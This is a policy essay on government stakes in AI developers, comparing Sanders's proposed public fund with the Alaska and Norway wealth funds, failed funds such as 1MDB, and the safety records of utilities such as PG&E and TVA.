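Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that hurt Americans. He argues that ordinary investors gain from a risky launch while other people suffer much of the harm, whereas the public would share in both the gains and the harm. A fund acting for everyone should therefore be more careful than one acting for investors.

But officials who receive the money may notice the gains more than the risks. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a reason to help the company grow. When OpenAI's 5% offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, so the government would have been regulating a company it partly owned.

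Of these proposals, Sanders's fund would give the government the most power to restrain AI developers but also the most reason not to use it, because the conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a strict safety rule cut AI companies' value by 10%. A 5% holding in OpenAI, at its March valuation, would lose about $4.3 billion, which is tiny relative to the federal budget. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person, a cut few politicians would want to explain to voters.

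The commission's independence is meant to protect against this, and its members' five-year terms would help. The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. However, the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020, and a president who could dismiss commissioners at will might be able to direct their votes.

A commission that helped to choose a developer's directors could use that power to press for model answers that favoured the government on elections, protests or a war. The bill's limit on party membership offers some protection, but all seven lists of candidates come from congressional leaders, who usually belong to the majority party. Non-voting shares would avoid almost all of this danger, but they would not improve safety.

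### Buying protection

A company might also give the government shares in the hope of better treatment. OpenAI's offer emerged days after Washington had delayed its GPT-5.6 model, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move". But Fortune (2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, long before the delay, so he may simply believe in it. OpenAI might also see giving up 5% of its shares voluntarily as a cheap way to avoid being forced to give up 50%.

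Even donating shares to the government in good faith could distort the market. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder would tend to protect established and well-connected companies. Altman's plan to include every leading developer would reduce the favour shown to OpenAI, but the government would still have a financial interest in those companies succeeding against newcomers.

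The president's own finances add to the worry. Fortune reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Outsiders can follow Intel's share price and public filings, but private companies in which the government holds stakes have no such filings, so a quiet favour would be much harder to spot.

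### The five questions

1. Who chooses the directors? Under Sanders's bill, the commission would elect as many as its half of the votes allowed, and it might deadlock with a founder or trust that held the other half of a special class. Altman and Trump have not said whether the public's shares would vote.

2. Who can stop a release or a use? The board still makes the decision under every proposal. The commission could influence it only through the directors it had elected. A golden share could give the government a direct veto, but none of the three proposals is known to include one.

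3. Who can change the rules? Congress could amend or repeal Sanders's law, and a company could not escape it by rewriting its charter. The terms of a voluntary stake would depend on the contract, which a later administration might renegotiate, as the Intel deal did with an earlier grant.

4. Who can enforce the rules in court? The government could collect unpaid shares, and the bill would raise its stake from 50% to 60% of a company that underpaid. The bill gives ordinary citizens no clear right to sue the commission for neglecting safety, and it shields the commission's directors from suits over decisions that put the public's interests first.

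5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? The commission could hire staff and pay for them from the fund, and its directors would see the company's internal information. It would have to publish its votes every quarter. A fund with 5% of the stock and no board seat would normally learn only what other shareholders do.

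## The record of resource funds and state shareholdings

Governments have run large investment funds for decades, usually to save some of their income from oil or minerals. These sovereign wealth funds have managed money with results ranging from excellent to disastrous. Most also own shares that carry votes, but they have used those votes cautiously. Alaska's fund, which Sam Altman took as a model for his plan, is the best-known example of a public dividend. Norway's fund is a large shareholder in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, so its votes give some idea of how a public owner might treat AI companies.

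### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling leases around Prudhoe Bay, North America's largest oil field, for $900 million. The state spent the money within a few years. In 1975 Terry Gardiner, a state legislator, asked in a letter to newspapers what had happened to it. According to slides from Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan policy forum, that question helped build support for saving future windfalls.

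The next year, voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. For newer leases, ordinary law sets the share at 50%, as Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) shows. The state may only invest the fund's principal, so politicians who want to spend it must first persuade voters to change the constitution. The amendment protects the fund's income much less, since that income goes into the state's general budget unless a law directs it elsewhere.

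Alaska paid its first dividend in 1982, giving each resident $1,000. The formula adds up the fund's realized income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, 21% of the $20 billion total would be $4.2 billion, and half of that would give 630,000 residents about $3,300 each. Because the formula covers five years, one year without income would cut this dividend by only a fifth.

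Oil revenue fell sharply after 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which left residents with $1,022 each. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled that the legislature's use of the fund's income is subject to the normal budget process, including the governor's veto. The state therefore did not have to pay the amount set by the dividend formula.

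A 2018 law limited how much the state can take from the fund each year. After a short transition, the limit became 5% of the fund's average market value over five earlier years. If that average is $80 billion, the state can take $4 billion, even in a year when markets fall. But the law doesn't divide the money between dividends and public services, so legislators fight over the split every year. In 2025 they settled on a dividend of $1,000. The old formula, which is still law, would have paid more than $3,000.

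Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for fifty years, but it does not guarantee the dividend. A 1997 resolution in the Alaska Legislature would have added that guarantee, but it never took effect. Two years later, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. The dividend gives residents a strong reason to defend the fund, but it also makes them reluctant to let the state use the earnings for schools and roads.

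Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although critics of universal payments often worry that people will stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments began in 1982. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people work less, but that residents also spend their dividends locally, which creates jobs. This fits their finding that businesses serving local customers did better than those selling elsewhere.

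This is good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't cause large numbers of people to stop working, but weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, since most Alaskan dividends have been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The payments also don't give residents any say over the companies whose shares the fund owns.

### Norway's fund

Norway saves much more of its oil money. The Government Pension Fund Global receives all the central government's net income from oil and gas, including taxes, earnings from the state's own stakes in fields, and dividends from Equinor, the state-controlled oil company. Parliament withdraws money each year to cover the gap between the government's other income and its spending.

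Under a guideline from 2001, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The fund held NOK 21,300 billion, according to a government white paper described in European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026), so 3% would be about NOK 640 billion a year. The guideline isn't legally binding, and Norway exceeded it during the pandemic, but governments of both left and right have largely kept to it.

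Norway's fund was worth $2.3 trillion by June 2026, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). That is roughly $410,000 for every Norwegian. Norwegians get no personal dividend but benefit through pensions, hospitals and other public services.

Norway also keeps the fund at a distance from politicians and from the oil business. The Ministry of Finance sets its mandate, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages it. Another ministry holds the state's 67% stake in the oil company Equinor. The fund invests only abroad, so a minister cannot use it to rescue a failing factory in Norway. It may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would instead give a public fund half of every class of shares in each AI company it covers.

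### Two funds that failed

Nauru is a Pacific island of about 12,000 people that grew rich from mining phosphate for fertilizer. After independence in 1968, it put part of the proceeds into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, which was meant to support the population once the phosphate ran out. By common estimates, the trust shrank from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to less than A$150 million in 2002.

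Nauru's trust bought hotels and office towers, backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed, and lost money to fraudsters. Nauru's governments also borrowed heavily to cover their deficits, using the trust's property as security. In 2004, receivers acting for a lender took over the trust's best-known building, a Melbourne skyscraper. Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015 and gave foreign donors seats on its governing committee.

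Malaysia's 1MDB, founded in 2009, began with borrowed money instead of savings. Prime Minister Najib Razak was also finance minister and chaired the fund's advisory board, and the fund's constitution required his written approval for major decisions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion and spent some of it on a yacht, paintings and luxury homes. 1MDB had three successive audit firms, and in 2016 the government classified the auditor general's report on the fund as an official secret. Malaysian courts later convicted Najib in cases arising from the scandal.

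| | Alaska | Norway | Nauru's old trust | 1MDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Oil and mineral income | Net oil and gas income | Phosphate income | Mostly debt |
| Limit on spending | Constitution protects the principal | Guideline of 3% a year | None that held | None that held |
| Who chose investments | A separate state corporation | The central bank | Politicians and their advisers | Managers, with the prime minister's approval |
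| Public accounts | Regular | Regular, with every vote disclosed | Hardly any | Late and unreliable |

Norway's written spending limit is weaker than Alaska's, but Norway has saved far more. Written rules help, but so do accounts that voters can see and a fund manager who doesn't answer to the politicians who want to spend the money.

### What research finds about fund governance

Edwin Truman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics built a scoreboard of 33 questions about each fund, such as whether it has a clear rule for withdrawals and whether an independent auditor checks its accounts. Truman and his co-workers answered the questions from public documents and converted the answers into a score out of 100. Norway's fund has ranked at or near the top. The scoreboard is useful for spotting secretive funds, but it measures disclosure and published rules, and politicians can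 ignore those rules.

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) covers 2,662 investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their governance were much more likely to invest at home, and they tended to buy into expensive industries whose valuations fell over the next year. Funds that used outside managers tended to buy into cheaper industries whose valuations then rose. This pattern fits what happened at 1MDB, but it doesn't prove that the politicians caused the bad timing, because countries that let politicians help govern their funds may differ in other ways.

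Public owners may also affect the companies they invest in. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson compared 1,018 purchases of listed shares by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private financial institutions. Share prices rose after both kinds of purchase, but by less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the gap to political influence. Their result suggests that a public stake can have a financial downside, but it doesn't show whether public owners make companies safer, because a director who delayed a dangerous product could also lower the share price.

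### How Norway votes at technology companies

In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its governance chief, set out the fund's official position on companies that make or use AI. They write that boards should be accountable for AI and that companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. They also want independent checks, and additional controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks. The fund leaves companies to decide when a system is too dangerous to release.

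At Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting, the fund sided with the board on 18 of 23 items, according to the voting record of Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs it. It supported all ten directors. It voted against the executives' pay and the company's stock plan, and for three proposals that the board opposed:

- giving every share one vote
- a report on the risks of how customers' data is used
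- an outside assessment of how Alphabet limits AI-generated misinformation.

Backers of the customer-data proposal wanted to know whether governments could use Google's cloud and AI products for surveillance and targeting, and they cited a $1.2 billion contract with Israel (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Alphabet replied that its existing safeguards and disclosures were good enough.

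The fund opposed four other proposals related to AI. One would have made the board's audit committee responsible for AI risk, which seems similar to the fund's own call for board accountability. The fund said Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk.

Alphabet's founders held 52.9% of the votes, so none of the five votes against its board could have succeeded without them. The proposal for one vote per share got 31.2%, even though most independent shareholders supported it, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting. Glass Lewis also found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, and the audit-committee proposal got 3.7%.

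Universal Asset Owners (2026) calculated that the fund's 1.17% of Alphabet's shares carried only 0.52% of the votes. Giving every share an equal vote would roughly double the fund's voting power, but 1.17% would still be far too little to decide anything alone. American shareholder proposals are also usually only advice to the board. If shareholders had passed the misinformation proposal, they would have been asking Alphabet to commission a report, not to change or withdraw a model.

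The fund has often been willing to take public positions on pay even when it might lose the vote. In November 2025 it opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, which could be worth about $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the votes. In 2026 it also backed all three shareholder proposals at the data-analysis company Palantir, although the founders' control made the proposals almost certain to fail.

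These cases are exceptions. The fund followed the board's recommendation on 94% of resolutions in 2025, ThePrint reports, which is why it was usually on the winning side. It supported 73 sustainability proposals from shareholders that year, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026). The fund also raises concerns with companies privately, and outsiders can't tell how often that works, but its public record contains no successful vote to restrain an AI product.

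### The ethics rules and Big Tech

Norway's fund can also act on principle without winning a vote, by selling its shares. Under guidelines from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends which to exclude. Norges Bank has made the final decisions since 2015. According to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026), the fund has excluded tobacco companies, makers of nuclear weapons, and more than 70 companies under its rule on coal.

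In August 2025 Norway's wealth fund excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's products in Gaza and the West Bank. The U.S. State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. The same reasoning might soon have applied to Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which also do business with the Israeli government. Selling those shares would have been a much bigger step. European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports that Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg told parliament the world's seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shareholdings.

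On November 4, 2025, Norway's government proposed pausing the oil fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, and parliament agreed the same day. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025), 85 of the 169 members voted for the change and 17 against. The governing Labour Party relied on conservative votes rather than its usual allies on the left. According to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, temporary rules still prevented the fund from excluding any company on ethical grounds as of October 2026.

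The pause is the closest thing to a test of whether a public fund will give up returns for principle, and Norway chose not to. Yet selling would not necessarily have lowered its returns, even with holdings this large. A fund that sells $50 billion of Microsoft stock can invest the money elsewhere, so it loses only if Microsoft later does better than what it buys instead. Suppose the excluded companies make up 8% of the fund's shares and beat the rest by five percentage points in a year. The fund's return on its shares would be 0.4 points lower, or nearly $7 billion on a portfolio of Norway's size. If they did worse than the rest, the fund would gain from having sold them.

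Fear of a worse return was one motive among several. Norway depends on the United States for its defence, and the US government had already objected over Caterpillar. Stoltenberg also argued that it was becoming hard to say when a company contributes to serious wrongdoing, a fair point about a business that sells general-purpose computing to thousands of customers. He called returns for future generations an ethical aim in themselves. But a public owner of AI companies would face all the same difficulties, including products with both good and bad uses and powerful governments that want the technology.

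In October 2026 a commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed permanent changes. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. In some cases, financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones.

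Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, objects that the largest technology companies would become "too big to exclude". Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broadly diversified without a company, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. These considerations would not protect a small company from a small country. The proposals now go to public consultation, after which the government will decide what to put forward, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

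The fund's success makes it harder to put ethics ahead of returns. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, writes that Norway's welfare state has become completely dependent on the fund's returns, and asks whether the country can still afford its ethical standards. An AI fund that paid every citizen a dividend could create the same dependence.

Even a fund with firm principles cannot restrain a company by selling its shares. If Norway had sold its stake in Alphabet, the buyers would have gained its voting rights, and Google could have kept serving the same customers.

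### A state with the votes to say no

Norway's 67% stake in Equinor lets the state elect the members of the body that appoints the board, and carry or defeat any ordinary resolution. In 2024, a group of investors proposed that Equinor bring its spending into line with the Paris climate agreement. The state voted against the proposal, and it failed. Norwegian governments generally treat the company as a commercial investment and leave business decisions to its board.

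Norway has limited oil production through its powers as a government. The waters around the Lofoten islands are rich in cod and probably contain oil, and Equinor long wanted to drill there. Successive governments have refused to open the area for licensing, which binds every oil company. If the state had instead used its shares in Equinor to keep the company out, competitors could still have drilled there.

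The Norwegian state had both a controlling stake in the company and the power to regulate it, and it used regulation to restrain the company. This is some evidence against the idea that the public needs shares to restrain a business. But it is only one company, and democratic governments own many others, including the power and water companies that supply much of the world.

### Why AI profits are harder to collect than oil

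Oil suits a public fund unusually well. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay before any company drilled there, and Norway controlled its part of the seabed, so both could set terms in advance. Oil output is easy to measure, and a company cannot move an oil field to a country with lower taxes. This helps explain how Norway can tax oil profits at 78% and still attract companies to drill.

AI developers own their models and can move the rights to them, along with much of the profit, to affiliates abroad. The value of a model's answers is also harder to measure than the flow of oil through a pipeline. An oil state can at least estimate its reserves, but even the leading AI companies can't reliably forecast when they will make large profits or which of them will survive.

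Supporters of public stakes have a good reply to part of this. Bruenig (2018) argues in *Social Wealth Fund for America* that a country can build a wealth fund without mineral wealth, for instance by requiring companies to hand over shares. Shares also solve much of the problem of companies shifting profits abroad, since a stake in the parent company covers its foreign subsidiaries too. Supporters can add that data centres and power lines stay where they are, so governments can charge for them much as they charge for oil leases.

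Holding shares does not reduce the uncertainty, however. Norway turned its oil, a single asset with a volatile price, into small stakes in thousands of companies. A fund that held only AI stock would instead tie the public dividend to one industry. It could reduce the risk by selling most of its AI shares and buying others, as Norway would, but it would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold.

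## Utilities: regulated, public and non-profit ownership compared

Water and electricity are much the same whoever supplies them, but their suppliers have different kinds of owners. Investors own some, governments own others, and customer-owned cooperatives serve much of rural America. Wales has a water company with no shareholders. Because these companies often face the same inspectors and laws, utilities are an unusually good industry for studying whether safe conduct comes from ownership or oversight.

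### How regulators set a utility's income

A city needs only one set of water pipes, so the company that owns them could charge almost anything. American states usually prevent this through rate-of-return regulation. A state commission works out what a private utility needs to spend, adds a reasonable profit on what it has invested, and sets prices to bring in that amount:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × asset base)

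The asset base is the money invested in plants, pipes and wires, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid for. Suppose an electricity company has a $2 billion asset base. Each year it spends $600 million on staff, fuel and repairs, loses $150 million of its assets' value to depreciation, and pays $50 million in tax. If the commission permits a 7% return, the company can earn $140 million on its assets, which brings its allowed revenue to $940 million. If it sells 4.7 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

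The company earns its profit on assets, while customers repay its operating costs with no markup. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this can lead a utility to build too much. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)* explains that this happens when the permitted return is higher than the return investors require.

Suppose this company's investors would accept a 6% return, and demand is outgrowing one of its power lines. The company could pay customers $30 million a year to use less electricity at busy times, but would make no profit on that. Or it could build another line for $500 million. In its first year the line would cost customers $45 million, made up of a $35 million return and $10 million of depreciation. Customers would be worse off, but investors would get $5 million more than they require.

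Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, found that American regulators tend to permit returns well above several benchmarks for the cost of capital. Utilities also choose when to ask for new rates, so their returns rise quickly when capital gets more expensive and fall slowly when it gets cheaper. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that raising the permitted return by one percentage point leads a utility to own 2% to 4% more capital.

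A utility that builds too much can also spend too little on maintenance. Commissions generally set rates from a forecast of costs, so a company that spends less than the forecast on inspections can often keep the difference until the next review. This gives it the same incentive as the private prison contractor in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, who saves money in ways the contract does not rule out.

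### Do public utilities break the law more often?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. It found that public facilities obeyed these laws less carefully than private ones, even though a government doesn't need to make a profit from its own utility.

The air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, nearly all the systems serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences such as facility size, earlier violations, local income and poverty, and state.

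| Violation | How common it was overall | Under public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air law | 11% of plants and hospitals a year | 9% more likely |
| Serious, often persistent breach of the air law | 5% of plants and hospitals a year | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated water | 0.15 per utility a year | 14% more |
| Failure to test water or report properly | 0.69 per utility a year | 29% more |

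Most of these violations are uncommon, so the absolute differences are small. Public ownership raised the yearly chance that a plant or hospital would violate the air pollution law by only about one percentage point. The largest gap was in testing and reporting, which depend more on management than on the cleanliness of the local river.

Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. A public power plant or hospital that broke the air law was about 20% less likely to pay a fine than a private one. Public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action, and the likelihood of any sanction under the air law differed by 1%, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

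Konisky and Teodoro explain both patterns through politics. A private utility can ask its commission to let it charge customers for a new filter, whereas the manager of a city utility may have to persuade elected officials to raise rates. A public manager also has less to fear from breaking the law. A fine comes out of public money, no regulator can credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town, and a public agency often has political allies who can get it an exemption.

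The study is observational, and public facilities may do harder work, such as treating patients whom other hospitals turn away. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to all large polluters, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically clear. They regard power plants and hospitals as the fairer comparison because public and private hospitals do much the same work, whereas the wider analysis compares facilities as different as city incinerators and aluminium smelters. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

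This evidence does not show that governments should sell their utilities. Konisky warned that privatization can lead to a loss of accountability and overspending on infrastructure, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might work instead.

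The finding supports the worry that a government owning half of an AI developer, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, would regulate it too gently. For example, a $1 billion federal fine would cost the public's fund $500 million.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a shareholder-owned company, supplies power and gas to about 16 million people in California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The court fined it $3 million and put it on probation for five years. The state commission's penalty was $1.6 billion.

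PG&E was still on probation in November 2018, when a worn, nearly century-old hook broke on one of its transmission towers. The loose cable started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. Courthouse News traces the fire to poorly maintained infrastructure, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E had little to gain from doing inspections well, because they are mostly an operating cost. The state commission did not catch the neglect in time. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site sympathetic to public power, argues that PG&E neglects old equipment because new projects are more profitable. That can't be the whole explanation, because PG&E would have earned a return on a replacement line too.

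Claims from this and other fires pushed PG&E into bankruptcy in January 2019. PG&E paid part of the compensation in its own stock, so a trust for fire victims owned more than a fifth of the company for a while. This made the victims' compensation depend on PG&E's share price but gave them no control over its safety work.

The bankruptcy prompted several plans for a new owner. The mayor of San Jose, with support from many other local leaders, proposed turning PG&E into a cooperative owned by its customers. In 2020 the state passed a law that set up a possible nonprofit successor, Golden State Energy, which the City of Berkeley (2025) called a critical first step toward replacing PG&E. PG&E left bankruptcy that summer, still owned by shareholders.

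San Francisco has tried to buy PG&E's grid within the city, but the company refused its offers in 2019 and 2020, according to ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener introduces bill to help cities 'break up'*. The city values the assets at $2 billion to $3 billion. PG&E says they are worth far more, and that customers would also have to pay for separating them from the rest of its grid. In 2026 state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to make it easier for public bodies to take over PG&E's property through the courts, but it stalled in a Senate committee that spring, according to Manatt's *California SB 875 Stalls in Senate* (2026).

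Sacramento's public utility scores far higher than PG&E in customer surveys. Supporters of a takeover can cite this, but customer satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, and Sacramento has fewer power lines running through dry forest. The Daily Journal reports that creating the Sacramento utility took from 1923 to 1946. A public PG&E would inherit PG&E's existing towers, and elected officials would have to raise rates to replace them.

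Private ownership does give investors a reason to worry about fires. PG&E's shares fell sharply in August 2026 when lawmakers filed a bill that gave utilities less protection from wildfire claims than the companies wanted (Good and Hering, 2026). Such claims probably deter utilities more than a $3 million fine, but they did not make PG&E replace the hook.

### Thames Water and Welsh Water

England and Wales privatized their water companies in 1989, and the companies started with almost no debt. The regulator Ofwat sets limits every five years on what each company can charge, and environmental agencies enforce the pollution laws.

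Thames Water serves about 16 million people in and around London. Investors led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it from 2006 to 2017, when its debt rose from about £3 billion to more than £10 billion while it paid large dividends. The debt had reached £19.81 billion by September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). In 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million over its sewage works and dividends, then let it postpone most of the payment because it was so short of money.

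Thames Water's senior creditors have offered to take over the company, putting in £3.5 billion of equity and writing off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the highest-ranking debt (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). The group includes the American fund managers Elliott Management and Silver Point Capital (The News International, *Thames Water creditors pitch $4.58bn equity as final rescue bid*, 2026). Thames recommended the plan to Ofwat, which was still reviewing it in early December. The creditors have also agreed to postpone repayments due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing on January 13 (Wraight, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*, 2026). If the rescue fails, the government could take temporary control.

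The creditors are also offering the government a golden share, partly to avoid public ownership. It would be the first in the water industry and would let ministers attend shareholder meetings and enforce the new owners' promises. This would give the government some control without making it responsible for the debt. The plan sets aside £1.47 billion for possible fines over the company's performance, according to EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026).

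Welsh Water's owner sold it in 2001 to Glas Cymru, a company limited by guarantee, the form that DeepMind's founders once wanted. Glas Cymru has members who oversee the board but hold no shares and receive no dividends, so any surplus goes into the network or toward lower bills. Welsh Water's debt fell from about 93% of the value of its regulated assets at the time of the purchase to around 60% by the early 2020s, while Thames moved toward insolvency over roughly the same period.

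Welsh Water's environmental record is much less impressive. In 2023 it admitted to the BBC that it had illegally released untreated sewage from dozens of treatment works. That year Ofwat put it in the lowest of three performance categories, along with Thames. In 2024 the company agreed to provide about £40 million in compensation after Ofwat found that it had misreported leaks and water use. In 2025 a court fined it £1.35 million for hundreds of failures to monitor what its works discharged.

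Southern Water and Welsh Water largely test their own sewage discharges under a system that England and Wales introduced around 2010. Staff at Southern Water, which had shareholders, abused this system by manipulating the samples that regulators relied on. Removing shareholders protected Welsh Water from excessive debt but did not make its reports accurate. It also made the company harder to penalise without hurting customers. There were no investors to pay the £40 million, so the cost had to come from money that would otherwise have benefited customers.

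### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a power company that the federal government has owned since 1933. It supplies electricity to about 10 million people. The president appoints its directors with the Senate's consent.

On December 22, 2008, a dike collapsed at TVA's coal plant in Kingston, Tennessee. About 1.1 billion gallons of wet coal ash poured into the river and across some 300 acres, destroying or damaging nearby homes. Many of the workers who cleaned it up later became ill, and some died. Workers blamed the ash and sued the contractor that managed the cleanup.

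TVA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that warnings about the ash ponds went back more than two decades and that TVA might have prevented the spill by acting on them. The inspector general also criticized TVA for limiting its public account of the causes to protect itself in court. Federal ownership had therefore not given managers enough reason to repair the dike or to be candid afterward.

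Tennessee fined TVA $11.5 million, about 1% of the $1.2 billion cleanup cost. TVA's customers paid for the cleanup through their electricity bills.

In 2014 a smaller spill at a plant owned by Duke Energy, an investor-owned company, sent coal ash into a river in North Carolina. Duke pleaded guilty to nine federal crimes and agreed to pay $102 million. The heavier penalty for a smaller spill fits the pattern that Konisky and Teodoro found, although prosecutors also had evidence about several of Duke's other plants. Neither kind of ownership prevented a spill. Both spills happened before the federal government adopted specific safety standards for coal-ash ponds at the end of 2014.

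TVA has also used its political connections to escape the law. In the 1970s it fought environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. Konisky and Teodoro recount that it lost in court but eventually won an exemption from Congress.

TVA's nuclear plants had a stronger inspector. In 1985 TVA shut down all its reactors because of safety problems, and it needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to restart them. One stayed closed until 2007. The commission could hold back a federal company because it could refuse permission to operate and had engineers who could judge for themselves whether a reactor was ready.

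### The owner or the inspector?

The evidence suggests that safe conduct depends more on inspection than on ownership, while sound finances depend more on ownership. Serious failures happened at investor-owned PG&E, government-owned TVA, and Welsh Water, which has no shareholders. In each case the inspectors had missed neglected equipment, relied on the company's own reports, or had no adequate rule to enforce. TVA's reactors are the best evidence that inspection can work, because the same owner that neglected its ash ponds had to satisfy an expert regulator before it could run the reactors.

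This conclusion is limited because these cases are famous for what went wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of owner behaves well. Konisky and Teodoro's much larger sample does show a difference between owners under the same laws. But they attribute this partly to regulation working less well on governments, so even there ownership matters partly because it affects the inspector.

A regulator's power also depends on whether the public can do without the company. Ofwat could not push Thames Water, which supplies London, too hard without risking the company's collapse. An AI developer could be in the same position if hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on its models.

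### What an AI utility would have to do

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". A developer could sell AI by the unit, as power companies sell electricity, without being regulated as a utility. Utility regulation would give a public body control over whom the developer serves, what it charges and whether it may operate.

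Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, explains that American law once treated many businesses this way, including railways, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths. No single feature defined them all, but other businesses tended to depend on them, and competition often worked badly because one or a few companies could serve the whole market or customers found it hard to switch. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) similarly compares AI models to the electricity system, and calls for a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI.

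A utility generally has a duty to serve any customer who pays and follows the rules, and must treat similar customers alike. These duties could stop a company that controls both computers and models from favouring itself. Vanderbilt University (2023) gives the example of Microsoft's cloud business preferring OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a stake, over OpenAI's competitors.

A duty to serve could, however, reduce safety by making it harder to refuse a dangerous customer. Suppose a security firm asks Northmere, the hypothetical developer, to let it use Northmere's model to test power grids for weaknesses, and Northmere suspects that the firm sells its findings to criminals. The law would have to specify how much evidence Northmere needs before it can refuse, and who settles the dispute.

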